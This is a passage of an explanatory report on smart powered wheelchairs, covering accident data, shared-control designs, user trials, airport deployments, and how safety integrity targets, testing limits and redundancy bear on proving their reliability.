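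Accident figures depend heavily on whom researchers ask and what they count. *Wheelchair-Related Accidents* covers 95 active users of manual and powered chairs, 55 percent of whom had at least one accident in three years. Tips and falls made up 88 percent of the 74 accidents, and accidental contact with an object or person made up 7 percent. *The dynamics of electric powered wheelchair sideways tips and falls* reports that over 87 percent of wheelchair users tipped or fell within three years, but this figure appears to be a share of accidents rather than of people. The University of Illinois News Bureau reports a survey in which 96 percent of 156 wheelchair and scooter users had fallen within a year, but the sample favoured people who had fallen before.

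Collisions are more common in care homes. Dickson, Gohil and Unsworth (2023), in *Powered mobility device use in residential aged care*, searched one year of records from 33 Australian homes for incidents with powered wheelchairs and mobility scooters. They found 55 incidents involving 30 residents: 32 collisions, 13 falls, three tips, three near misses, and four cases in which a resident went missing. The rider had no apparent injury in 23 incidents and needed first aid in 30, mostly for broken skin. The other two incidents involved suspected fractures, both while the resident was getting into or out of a stationary device.

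These records don't give a risk per rider, because the researchers did not know how many residents used such devices. They also understate the harm to other people, because the severity grade covered only the rider's injuries. Eight incidents involved another person, who was hit in five of them. If a chair broke a bystander's toe and the rider was unhurt, the record would show an incident without apparent injury.

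Uncontrolled movement ranked first in Wang's figures from the US regulator, probably because people contact a regulator when they suspect a product defect. None of these sources is wrong, but a designer who reads only one will protect riders against only some of the dangers.

Obstacle sensors can prevent many of the collisions in care homes, but most of these collisions cause minor injuries. Sideways tips and falls while moving from the chair to the bed are more likely to require medical attention. The sensors don't prevent those falls, and they help little against tips unless they can detect a drop beside the wheels. Hard braking can also throw an unbelted rider from the seat, so a smart wheelchair that prevents ten bumps against furniture but causes one such fall has probably done more harm than good.

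### How NavChair divided control

In shared control, the user and the computer both shape the machine's movement. The NavChair is a clear example of how a program can divide control between them. Its computer kept a map of small squares around the chair and counted how often the 12 ultrasonic sensors had detected an object in each one. From this map, it calculated a histogram with one number for each direction, which combined the certainty and closeness of the obstacles there.

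An earlier version of the program searched the histogram for the open direction closest to the one the rider had chosen. Levine, Bell and Koren, who worked on the project, explain that this method worked well on robots but felt sudden and unpredictable to a person in the seat. The new version added a second curve to the histogram, a parabola with its lowest point at the joystick's direction:

s(θ) = h(θ) + k × (θ − θ_rider)²

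Here h(θ) is the obstacle number for direction θ, θ_rider is the direction of the joystick, and k sets the parabola's steepness. The chair drives in the direction where the sum s is lowest. The table shows an invented example in which the rider steers straight at an obstacle.

| Direction | Obstacle number h | Sum with a flat curve (k = 0.005) | Sum with a steep curve (k = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
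| Straight ahead | 10 | **10** | **10** |
| 10° right | 6 | 6.5 | 11 |
| 20° right | 2 | 4 | 22 |
| 30° right | 1 | 5.5 | 46 |

With the flat curve, the lowest sum is 4, so the chair swerves 20 degrees to the right and passes the obstacle. With the steep curve, the lowest sum is 10, so the chair keeps to the rider's direction. A separate routine then slows it smoothly and stops it a set distance from the obstacle. The designer can therefore change one number to set how much control the rider has over direction, while the computer still controls speed near obstacles.

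The NavChair's mode for open rooms used a wide curve. Its mode for doorways used a narrow one, which gave the program less influence so that it wouldn't steer away from the doorposts. The chair also needed a way to choose between modes, because a rider facing a door may not want to go through it. One method combined sonar readings with a map of the building to estimate which mode was most likely to be right.

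Simpson and colleagues tested the modes with a single able-bodied driver. In a slalom, the driver averaged 9.4 seconds over ten runs with assistance and 7.1 seconds over ten runs without it. The smallest distance to an obstacle rose from 53 to 59 centimetres with assistance. In the doorway mode, the chair got through an 81-centimetre opening 70 percent of the time. It usually failed when it approached at an angle, and the driver then had to back up and try again. Without assistance, the driver could pass through gaps barely wider than the chair.

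For that driver, six more centimetres of clearance hardly justified taking a third longer. The help was much more useful to someone who could not see. Levine and colleagues had a blindfolded person drive along a U-shaped hallway about 30 metres long, pointing the joystick straight ahead or towards a wall. The chair averaged almost 0.8 metres per second, about half the speed of an experienced sighted driver, and did not hit anything. However, a blindfolded volunteer can still hold a joystick steadily and remember the task, which some intended riders cannot.

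### Fifteen tasks by voice

The 2002 voice experiment with the NavChair's developers also used able-bodied drivers. In *Design and validation of an intelligent wheelchair towards a clinically-functional outcome* (2013), Boucher and colleagues instead tested nine people who drove powered wheelchairs every day. The participants were 31 to 85 years old and had multiple sclerosis, spinal cord injuries, arthritis or a history of stroke. Each attempted 15 tasks from an established test of wheelchair skills, first with an ordinary joystick and then by voice, with automated manoeuvres such as parking and passing through a door.

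The riders held down a button while speaking and could phrase their requests freely. A commercial recogniser got 19 percent of their words wrong. A second program used its output to estimate the probability of each of 27 possible commands, and asked the rider to repeat or clarify when the evidence was too weak. On average, a rider gave 130 commands in the test and answered 21 such questions, and the chair carried out five wrong actions. Asking questions thus removed most of the recogniser's errors, but five wrong actions in one test session are still a lot for a machine that carries a person.

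With the joystick, all nine riders completed every task safely. By voice, they completed 94.8 percent of the tasks, and the examiners judged 97 percent safe. The failures were concentrated in a few tasks:

| Task | Riders who completed it by voice | Riders who did it safely by voice |
|---|---|---|
| Turning while driving forward | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Turning while reversing | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Turning by 180 degrees | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
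| Driving 100 metres in a hallway | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| The other 11 tasks | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Two of the nine riders could not drive safely along a hallway, a routine trip for a wheelchair user, which the average does not show. Part of the reason was a delay of about two seconds between the spoken command and the movement. At its average speed of 0.26 metres per second, the chair travelled about half a metre in that time. The voice system also offered few choices of how far to turn. Eight rehabilitation professionals tried the same automated chair with a keyboard, which had a delay of half a second. They completed 99 percent of the tasks and did all of them safely. The voice control seems to have caused more trouble than the navigation software.

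Over about nine kilometres of driving by all 17 participants, the researchers recorded 4.7 collisions and 1.8 lighter grazes per kilometre. None was serious, and the low speed must have helped. Some occurred because the laser scanners could not detect objects close to the chair's sides, or because aluminium plates on wall corners reflected the beam. In other cases, the rider's feet had pushed a front scanner out of alignment. The chair is meant for people with spasms, so a single kick could disturb the driving and disable the collision protection at the same moment.

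The comparison with the joystick is also of limited relevance to the people who most need voice control. All nine riders could already drive well by hand and had almost seven years of experience on average, but only about half an hour of training in the automated mode. Someone who can't move a joystick would score zero with it, so a voice-controlled chair that is safe in 97 percent of tasks might be a great improvement for them.

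### Fewer collisions, but not for every rider

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoNav Chair*, compared three ways of driving through the same narrow corridor: by joystick alone, with the computer alone, and with shared control. In shared control, the computer plans a path, and the rider can change it with the joystick. The chair follows a weighted average of the two:

reference path = w × rider's path + (1 − w) × planned path

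The weight w rises with the number of joystick signals the rider has recently given. The printed rule is w = 1 − e^k, where k is the number of signals, but that would make w negative. The intended rule is presumably w = 1 − e^(−k), which gives the rider 63 percent of the weight after one signal and 95 percent after three. This is sensible for a rider who corrects the chair deliberately, but a tremor can also produce many signals, and the rule would then give the rider the most influence when the joystick is least reliable.

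Twenty-one healthy adults, 20 of whom had never used a wheelchair, drove the course twice in each mode. The course was about 25 metres long, with eight whiteboards and two inflatable figures as obstacles.

| | Joystick alone | Computer alone | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 42 runs | 27 | 158 | 18 |
| Average time | 92 s | 73 s | 73 s |
| Runs that ended early after a collision | 2 | 2 | 5 |
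| Participants who liked this mode best | 6 | 0 | 15 |

The paper's summary says that shared control had significantly fewer collisions, but this is true only compared with the computer alone. The difference between 18 and 27 collisions could be chance. Everyone also drove with the joystick first, the computer second and shared control last, so they knew the course best when they used shared control. A fairer test would vary the order. The runs that ended early count against shared control, which had more of them than the other two modes combined. Xu and colleagues left those runs out of the average times.

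The clearest result is that the computer drove badly by itself, hitting something almost four times per run although nothing in the corridor moved. Xu and colleagues explain that it aimed for the shortest route, which passed close to the obstacles. Shared control worked better mainly because a healthy person corrected the computer, whereas the NavChair's computer was supposed to correct the person. A rider who can't react quickly enough to correct the chair would benefit much less from the CoNav design, and might come closer to the 158 collisions.

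A French trial gives better evidence that assistance can help wheelchair users. Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues (2021), in *SWADAPT1*, tested 23 people with neurological conditions who regularly used powered chairs. Sensors measured the distance to nearby objects, and a program gradually changed the chair's speed and direction when the rider came too close to one. Each rider drove three courses both with and without the assistance, in random order. Neither the riders nor the observers were told whether the assistance was on, though some riders may have felt the chair slow down.

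On the hardest course, which included a narrow corridor and a simulated lift, the riders had 46 collisions without assistance and 15 with it. The share of riders with at least one collision fell from 61 to 39 percent. On the two easier courses, the difference was too small to be convincing. According to the summary, the assistance did not reduce the speed of movement, but on the hardest course it increased the average time by 3 percent, from 173.5 to 178.8 seconds. That increase seems small compared with the two-thirds reduction in collisions.

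The individual results are more mixed. On the hardest course, eleven riders had fewer collisions with assistance, seven had the same number, and five had more. Four of those five had no collisions without it. This may be partly chance, because a rider with no collisions can't improve. It also fits the NavChair team's finding that assistance tended to help people with driving difficulties and hinder those without them. Leblong and colleagues had excluded people who found it hard to drive safely, in case the assistance failed. That was a reasonable precaution, but the trial may have missed the people who would gain the most.

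### A spoken destination and a held joystick

Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) used speech for a less urgent job than steering. Mandel, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Wheelchair with Semi- and Fully Autonomous Navigation*, had 16 people drive between a conference room, a break area and a lobby in Italy, while 36 others acted as a crowd. To start a self-driven trip, the rider did the following:

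1. The rider pressed a key to switch on the driving mode.
2. The rider spoke the name of a destination shown on the screen, and a speech recogniser (Whisper) and a language program interpreted it.
3. The rider checked the selected destination and confirmed it with another key.
4. The rider pushed the joystick away from its centre and held it there, which let the chair drive.

On these trips, riders used the joystick only as a dead-man switch, not to steer, and could interrupt the trip at any time by letting go. If the speech recogniser missed a word or confused two destinations, the rider could correct this before the chair moved. The dead-man switch avoids most of the problems of a spoken stop, but only for riders who can hold a joystick and release it reliably.

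Mandel and colleagues' driving assistant checked commands from the joystick and the route planner 50 times a second. Like the SAMS system, it calculated the area the chair could cover and compared it with a map of obstacles. If something was in the way, it steered towards the free side, or stopped the chair if there was no free side. A newer version stacked several of these areas vertically so that it could check for tabletops as well as table legs, and it also mapped holes in the floor.

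The assistant rarely had to intervene when the planner was driving, because the planner already kept its distance from obstacles. In the joystick trip that the researchers show for comparison, the assistant changed the speed much more often. A competent rider may also trigger frequent interventions, for example by steering straight at a doorpost and planning to turn at the last moment, because the assistant has to respond to where the chair is heading now.

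On the first trip that riders drove themselves, there was no crowd. On later trips, the crowd walked along with the chair, stood in the lobby, or came towards it. Riders gave the chair an average of 2.4 for security on a scale from −3 to 3, but only 0.5 for speed, and some called it too slow. Mandel and colleagues conclude that the chair avoided collisions reliably. They base this on the recorded paths, which stayed within the corridors and curved around people. They don't give a collision count, and the paths can't show whether a footrest brushed somebody's leg. The program also treated people as ordinary obstacles, so it didn't account for where they were about to walk.

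The researchers tried to make the chair behave more considerately around people by replacing part of its planner with a neural network. The existing planner compared 375 possible movements, up to 1.7 seconds ahead, by scoring each for obstacles, progress and other criteria. The network instead learned to imitate about 35 hours of recorded driving, but the network was not stable enough for long-term real-world use.

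Mandel and colleagues now want to train several simulated robots together to get more varied data, which suggests that lack of variety was the main problem. Good drivers rarely get into difficult positions. If somebody stepped out in front of the chair once every two hours, the network would have seen only 17 or 18 examples in 35 hours of driving. Imitation also lets small errors grow. A network that steers slightly too close to a wall reaches a position that the recorded drivers avoided, so it has fewer examples of how to get back, and its next command is likely to be worse. The driving assistant could still stop the chair before it hit the wall, but the chair would be of little use if this happened every few minutes.

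### From the test course to the airport

Self-driving wheelchairs have reached the public mainly at airports. Mandel and colleagues report that a chair developed by Panasonic and the Japanese manufacturer WHILL has been tested at several airports, including Tokyo Haneda and Amsterdam Schiphol. Xu and colleagues list WHILL's self-driving chair as available at selected airports, with a two-dimensional lidar and no shared control. Unlike the driver of a NavChair, the passenger therefore does not share the steering with the chair.

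An airport is a much easier place for such a chair than a city street. The operator can map the route in advance, limit the speed, and choose a level route. If the chair stops in a wide concourse, an employee can push it to the gate, so a fail-safe design that stops the chair is adequate for most faults.

However, the chair's safety also depends on its map, because its lidar misses descending stairs and escalators and the route has to avoid them. If the chair misjudges its position by several metres, a route that is safe on the map may lead to the top of the stairs. Barriers that the lidar can detect, or a sensor aimed at the floor, would protect the passenger even then.

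Requests for remote help can also pile up, as they did for Waymo's cars. If a fire alarm stops 30 chairs and two remote employees each take two minutes per chair, the last passenger waits half an hour. Ordinary airport staff therefore need to know how to release the brakes and push the chairs by hand.

The safety record of such a service depends partly on who keeps it, because an operator that reports a number of trips without an incident has also decided what counts as an incident. The rule in the Australian care homes, which based severity only on the rider's injuries, would leave out most of the harm to other travellers. A useful record would include every contact with a person or object, every fall from the seat, hard automatic stops, and trips that an employee had to finish. It should also come from someone other than the company that sells the chairs, or at least be open to outside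 checks.

### Who should have the last word?

A rider may have a good reason to drive forward when a smart wheelchair refuses to move. In *Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics*, 11 wheelchair users logged their collisions on a good day and a bad day. They often pushed doors open with the chair on purpose. A chair that prevents every contact would stop them from doing this and might leave them waiting for somebody to open the door.

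The same logs also contain evidence for letting the computer intervene. On bad days, riders made about as many deliberate contacts as usual, but they made more accidental ones and misjudged doorways more often. Two of the 11 riders could not drive at all on a bad day. A fixed level of assistance would therefore be too strong on some days and too weak on others. A NavChair-style program could let the rider choose the steepness of its curve each morning.

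Many people who work in disability and aged care defend the "dignity of risk", people's right to choose activities that could hurt them. Australian care homes must accommodate residents' choices even when these carry some risk. Dickson and colleagues write that taking away a powered chair can cause psychological harm, because users may come to regard its wheels as their legs. Residents in an earlier study feared that staff would take away their chairs after a collision. That fear may lead people to hide small accidents, which makes it harder to prevent later ones.

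This argument is strongest when the rider is the only one at risk. An adult who wants to drive down a steep ramp is making a similar choice to one who cycles in traffic. But a person walking along a care home corridor has not agreed to the risk of being hit by the chair, which may weigh more than that person and the rider together. So it is easier to justify a computer that overrides the rider near other people than one that blocks the rider from taking a rough path in an empty park.

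### Riders who might otherwise get no chair

For some people with dementia or other cognitive impairments, the alternative to a chair that overrides them is no powered chair at all. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) reports that many institutions have banned powered wheelchairs entirely, while others screen out residents who can't drive safely. It cites an estimate that about 65 percent of older people in Canadian institutions have cognitive impairments. Under a ban, those who can't walk or propel a manual chair depend on others to get around.

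How and colleagues built an add-on system that leaves the rider as much control as possible. A camera measures the distance to obstacles ahead. If something is too close, the system blocks the joystick only in that direction, so the rider can still turn away. If the chair stays stopped for about two seconds, a recorded voice suggests a way out, such as "try turning left". In 100 test runs towards a wall, a walking frame, a cane and a person, the chair stopped every time, though it was moving at only 0.16 metres per second.

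The system did less well with the people it was meant for. Of five residents who enrolled, two completed the trial, each driving an obstacle course on ten days. The first, a 69-year-old with mild impairment, avoided collisions on right turns in only one of ten attempts without the system and in all ten with it, but on left turns the number fell from eight to seven. The second, a 62-year-old with moderate impairment, drove straight ahead successfully seven times without the system and ten times with it. Both found driving less demanding with the system, but neither completed the course faster, and they followed only 77 and 56 percent of the spoken suggestions.

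The chair still hit things, partly because its camera could not see to the sides or behind. A trial with two riders is far too small to establish that such a system would let institutions lift their bans, but it shows why a perfect score in runs towards a wall is not enough: people also turn, reverse and misunderstand instructions.

The evidence supports dividing authority unequally between the rider and the computer. In ordinary surroundings, either should be able to stop the chair, and neither should be able to cancel the other's stop at full speed. If the computer blocks a movement towards a door or table, the rider could hold a second control to switch to the slow, low-force mode that swing doors require. The chair should not offer this option in front of a staircase or a person. A therapist could leave the option off for a rider who can't understand the difference, preferably after trying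 it with them. Road crossings need a separate rule, because stopping there may be the most dangerous choice.

### Over-reliance and the off switch

Assistance can fail because riders trust it too much, or because they dislike it and turn it off. For *Exploring Powered Wheelchair Users and Their Caregivers’ Perspectives on Potential Intelligent Power*, Kairy, Rushton and colleagues (2014) showed 12 powered wheelchair users and four caregivers a four-minute video of a smart wheelchair, then interviewed them. A 22-year-old man with muscular dystrophy feared that he would rely on it too much and that it "could make me lazy". Probably the same man, since the age, diagnosis and driving experience match, thought the chair would react faster than he could if somebody appeared at a corner. A 25-year-old woman trusted her own reflexes more than the chair's.

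These are opinions about a video, but the first man's worry is reasonable. A rider who has learned that the chair stops at walls may pay less attention to its path. The assistance that Leblong and colleagues tested stops for objects that stick up from the floor, but not for a hole or the edge of a kerb. The joystick feels the same in both cases, so a rider could easily expect the chair to stop at a kerb too. Researchers could measure this by letting people use the assistance for several weeks, then comparing how closely they watch the floor with it on and off.

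Assistance doesn't have to weaken a rider's skills. In a British project described by How and colleagues, four children with cerebral palsy trained on a smart wheelchair twice a week for eight weeks. Three learned at least three driving skills that they could use without help, and their trainers reduced the assistance as they improved. The trainers' decisions probably mattered as much as the chair. An older rider with a progressive disease may instead need assistance that increases over the years.

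There is less evidence on how often riders would turn the assistance off. In an earlier project that How and colleagues summarise, six older people with mild dementia tried a chair with a contact-sensitive skirt. One got around better and felt better, while another disliked the chair's slow speed and bulky appearance. In a Spanish project, riders with high cognitive ability may have fought the assistance. In the CoNav trial, people who had used a joystick or wheelchair before were more likely to prefer driving by hand. These results suggest that skilled riders would switch the assistance off fairly often, but they do not show what those riders do at home, where no researcher is watching and the doorways are the same every day.

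Mandel and colleagues collected a more direct measure, the share of time riders held the joystick during self-driven trips, which they treat as a sign of trust. It is only a partial sign, because a rider may hold the joystick out of habit while looking at a phone, or let go because of a tired arm. Chairs in daily use could record the same signal, along with each manual override and its location. If most riders override the chair at the same doorway, the safety margin there is probably too large.

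Designers can also make it safer to turn off obstacle avoidance. A rider who turns it off to get close to a table may forget to turn it back on, and may then drive towards a staircase without it. An override that works only while the rider holds a button, and that limits the chair to a slow walking pace, would let the rider reach the table and would end when they release the button. For riders who can't hold a button, the override could expire after 20 seconds.

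## How much reliability is needed, and can testing prove it?

Drop-off sensors and brake circuits can fail too, so wheelchair designers have to decide how often each safety function can be allowed to fail. The acceptable rate varies across the chair because some failures are more dangerous than others. A display that goes blank once a month is a nuisance, but a drop-off sensor that fails once a month could send the rider down a staircase.

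### Setting a target for one hazard

Engineers base the target on how severe the harm would be, how often people come near the hazard, and whether they could still avoid it. IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022), a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, turns this into a calculation. The engineer describes an accident scenario and its severity, chooses the highest rate of such accidents that society would accept, and works back to the permitted failure rate of the safety function. In simplified form:

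permitted failure rate = tolerable accident rate / (E × H)

E is the share of driving time the chair spends near the hazard. H is the chance that the rider can't avoid the harm once the safety function has failed.

Suppose, as an invented example, that society accepts one crippling or fatal fall down a staircase in 100,000 years of use. At 1,000 hours of driving a year, that is 10⁻⁸ falls an hour. Suppose also that the chair spends 2 percent of its driving time near stairs, and that a rider with a joystick would let go in time to stop in nine cases out of ten. The drop-off protection can then fail at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, or once in 200,000 hours. If the rider steers by voice and has no other way to stop, the protection must be ten times as reliable, failing at most once in two million hours.

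Many machine builders use a chart with a few categories instead. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes one from the machinery standard ISO 13849. The engineer chooses between slight and serious injury, between rare and frequent exposure, and between harm that people can avoid and harm they can hardly avoid. For serious injury and frequent exposure, the chart requires the equivalent of safety integrity level (SIL) 2 if people can avoid the harm and SIL 3 if they can hardly avoid it. SIL is a grade from 1 to 4 for how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously.

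The calculated targets for the staircase correspond to SIL 1 and SIL 2, so the chart is one level stricter for both riders. The chart has only two exposure categories, so a chair that spends 2 percent of its time near stairs can fall into the same category as one that is always near them. The chart also has a built-in tolerable accident rate that its users never see. The IEC report works backwards from such charts to recover that rate.

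### Failures per hour and percentage accuracy

For a function in frequent or constant use, each SIL covers a tenfold range of failure rates:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures if one chair ran day and night |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
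| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

These rates apply to the whole function, from the sensor to the brakes. They look extremely low for one chair, but failures add up across a fleet. If 10,000 chairs each drive 1,000 hours a year, a function with a rate of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour will fail dangerously about once a year somewhere in the fleet.

Developers of learned components usually report percentage accuracy instead. A network that classifies ten camera images a second with 99 percent accuracy makes 360 errors an hour. If one error in a million were dangerous, a dangerous error would occur about every 2,800 hours, which is 36 times the maximum rate for SIL 1. If every error were dangerous, the network could misclassify only about three images in a trillion to meet a target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour.

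This comparison is rough because it treats each image separately. If the network misclassifies a glass door in one image, it will probably do so in the next, so errors come in runs. This means fewer separate incidents, but a run of errors is harder for the rest of the system to smooth out than a single error.

Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, applies the hourly figures to random hardware failures and lists the avoidance of design faults as a separate requirement. A manufacturer could therefore calculate that the computer running a neural network meets the hourly figure for SIL 3 without knowing how often the network mistakes a staircase for a dark carpet.

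### What 50,000 trips without an incident show

Silk reports in Travel Weekly that self-driving wheelchairs at the Miami and Los Angeles airports have completed about 50,000 "missions" without a safety incident. The figure comes from Envoy, the American Airlines subsidiary that operates the wheelchairs. A clean record limits how high the risk can plausibly be, but it doesn't mean the risk is zero.

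Let p be the chance of an incident on one trip. If p stays the same and the trips are independent, the chance of n trips without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 50,000 trips without an incident, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk of 6 in 100,000, or one incident in about 17,000 trips. The confidence level is 95 percent because, if the risk were higher, the chance of seeing no incidents in that many trips would be less than one in 20. Envoy's chairs serve about 120 passengers a day, so a risk at the upper bound would mean two or three incidents a year. A single incident in the 50,000 trips would have raised the bound to about 9.5 in 100,000.

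The rule assumes that future trips will resemble past ones and that someone recorded every incident. Both assumptions are uncertain here. Silk does not define "safety incident", and a chair that bumps a suitcase may not count as one. The chairs also drive back empty after each trip. If those journeys count as missions, passengers made only about 25,000 trips, and the bound for passenger trips is 12 in 100,000.

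The record also covers only passengers who can walk, because attendants still push those who can't. AARP reports that a representative monitors the chairs as they move around the airport. The clean record therefore reflects chairs monitored by an employee and doesn't apply to a chair that drives unsupervised.

WHILL, the chairs' manufacturer, reports over a million rides worldwide and a "consistent safety record", according to AviationPros' *WHILL expands autonomous mobility to 25 airports worldwide*. A consistent record can include incidents, so the rule of three doesn't apply to this figure. If there had been no incidents, the bound would be 3 in a million.

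To compare the airport record with the SIL bands, we have to convert trips to hours. If a trip takes 12 minutes, 50,000 trips amount to 10,000 hours, and the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁴ incidents an hour. That is 30 times the upper limit of SIL 1. The chairs may be much safer than this, but 10,000 hours are too few to show it.

### Why more testing is not enough

The rule of three also gives the testing time for any target. In the table, "failure-free" means without a single dangerous failure.

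| Target, in dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One chair, day and night | 1,000 chairs, 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 100 years |

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes this argument for aircraft. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average for its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

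Proving reliability can still take too long even if engineers fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli made such an extrapolation with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aircraft target, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

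Faults that cause frequent failures show up early in testing, leaving the rare ones. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The paper also cites data from large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

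Littlewood and Strigini derive a simple forecast for an observer who has nothing to go on but a clean record. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failure, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failure is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For the airport chairs, this means even odds that the next 50,000 trips will also be free of incidents, but only a 5 percent chance that the next million will be. An observer with good reasons to trust the design can be more optimistic, but that confidence comes mostly from those reasons. Someone who expects a million more hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test must have expected nearly that many before the test.

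### Fleets, simulation, proof and near misses

A large fleet collects hours quickly. Ten thousand chairs driving eight hours a day would reach 30 million hours in about a year. However, the manufacturer has to put the chairs into service before it has the evidence, so passengers and bystanders take part in the test. The hours also count only for similar conditions, so a year in level concourses provides little evidence about reliability on ramps, however large the fleet. A reasonable compromise is to start at low speed with staff nearby and relax these limits as evidence accumulates.

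Simulation avoids the risk to passengers. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) acknowledged that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks each result as right or wrong can be trusted. If the simulator wrongly assumes that laser light always bounces off glass, even a billion simulated hours will not include a collision with a glass door that the sensor missed. Simulation is therefore more useful for finding failures, which engineers can confirm on a real chair, than for proving that none remain.

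A manufacturer can also point to its record with earlier products, though a company building its first self-driving chair has no such record. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success in the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has about an 8 percent chance of falling short.

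Mathematical proof can replace testing for a small part of the system. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, applied it to a car whose speed control resembles the Simplex architecture. A safety controller checks the acceleration that the main controller requests. The proofs allow any request within fixed limits, so they hold for any main controller that stays within them, including a neural network. The researchers proved for five designs that the car never exceeds a set speed at or beyond a critical position, such as a stop line. They also found dangerous special cases caused by small changes in the decision rules.

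Engineers have to test the proof's assumptions separately, as with the SAMS braking program. A proof can also contain mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

Dividing the job between a learned controller and a separate monitor reduces the testing needed the most. Suppose the controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to stop one such command in 10,000. If the two are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in 10 million hours on average (10⁻⁷ per hour). Showing the controller's rate takes about 3,000 failure-free hours, and showing the monitor's takes 30,000 staged dangerous commands without a miss. A company can do both within months, whereas testing the complete chair to the same level would take 30 million hours. The monitor's figure is also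 a realistic target. British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite set one failure in 10,000 demands as the best rate that can be assumed for safety software.

Near misses provide data long before anyone gets hurt. If engineers knew that there was one collision for every 1,000 near misses, they could infer a collision rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour from a near-miss rate of 10⁻² an hour, which takes a few thousand hours to measure. But the ratio is hard to know in advance, and it differs between hazards. A wheelchair whose sensors miss glass, for example, drives into a glass door at full speed without any near misses first. Near misses are therefore more useful for finding what to fix than for proving a low accident rate.

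How much reliability this evidence can demonstrate depends on the system. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini rejected a fixed limit that other writers had attributed to them, which held that nobody can justify claiming fewer than 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. They reasoned that a protection system with a few lines of code allows far stronger claims than a huge network of interacting programs. This is a reason to put a wheelchair's safety function in a small separate circuit.

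### Two channels with a shared weakness

Designers often duplicate a safety function so that one channel still works when the other fails. If each channel fails once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in 10,000. Under that assumption, redundancy can achieve very high reliability without making either channel more reliable.

The result changes a great deal if some failures have a common cause, such as water in a shared plug. Suppose a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. The chance that both fail is then:

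0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

That is about once in 925 demands, almost eleven times as often as with independent failures. The shared cause produces nearly all of these failures, so adding a third channel with the same weakness would only reduce the rate to about once in 1,000 demands. Lundteigen notes that ISO 13849 requires designers to include common-cause failures in their calculations.

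Having separate teams write versions of a program does not guarantee that the versions will fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program, all written from the same specification, on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 percent of the inputs. Multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

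Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 99 percent of inputs are so easy that no version fails on them, and each version fails on half of the remaining 1 percent. Each version then fails once in 200 inputs. Two versions fail together once in 400 inputs, even if neither team ever saw the other's work, compared with once in 40,000 if their failures were independent.

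The same reasoning applies to neural networks as to those 27 hand-written programs. If the photographs used to train two networks show staircases only in daylight, both networks may miss a staircase in the dark. Giving the networks different starting values or numbers of layers doesn't supply the missing photographs. If the networks also share a camera, glare affects both at once.

Speech recognition is much harder for some speakers than for others. All eight services that Alsayegh and Masood tested did much worse on severe dysarthria than on mild. For example, two services might each get 5 percent of one speaker's words wrong and 60 percent of another's. If both speakers say the same number of words, each service's average error rate is 32.5 percent, and assuming independence would predict that both services get the same word wrong 11 percent of the time. The true figure is about 18 percent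 if their errors are unrelated for each speaker, and higher if they tend to get the same words wrong. For the second speaker alone, it is at least 36 percent, so a second service would be a poor backup for the person who needs it most.

*Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that separately developed software versions improve reliability, but no agreement on how much. Channels that work on different physical principles, such as a laser scanner, an ultrasonic sensor and a bumper switch, are a safer choice. They still share the chair's battery, so the chair also needs its spring brakes.

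The number of double failures is also hard to measure. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million hours, the system would be far less reliable than calculated, yet testers could run it for 100 years and probably never see a double failure.

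### What an update does to the record

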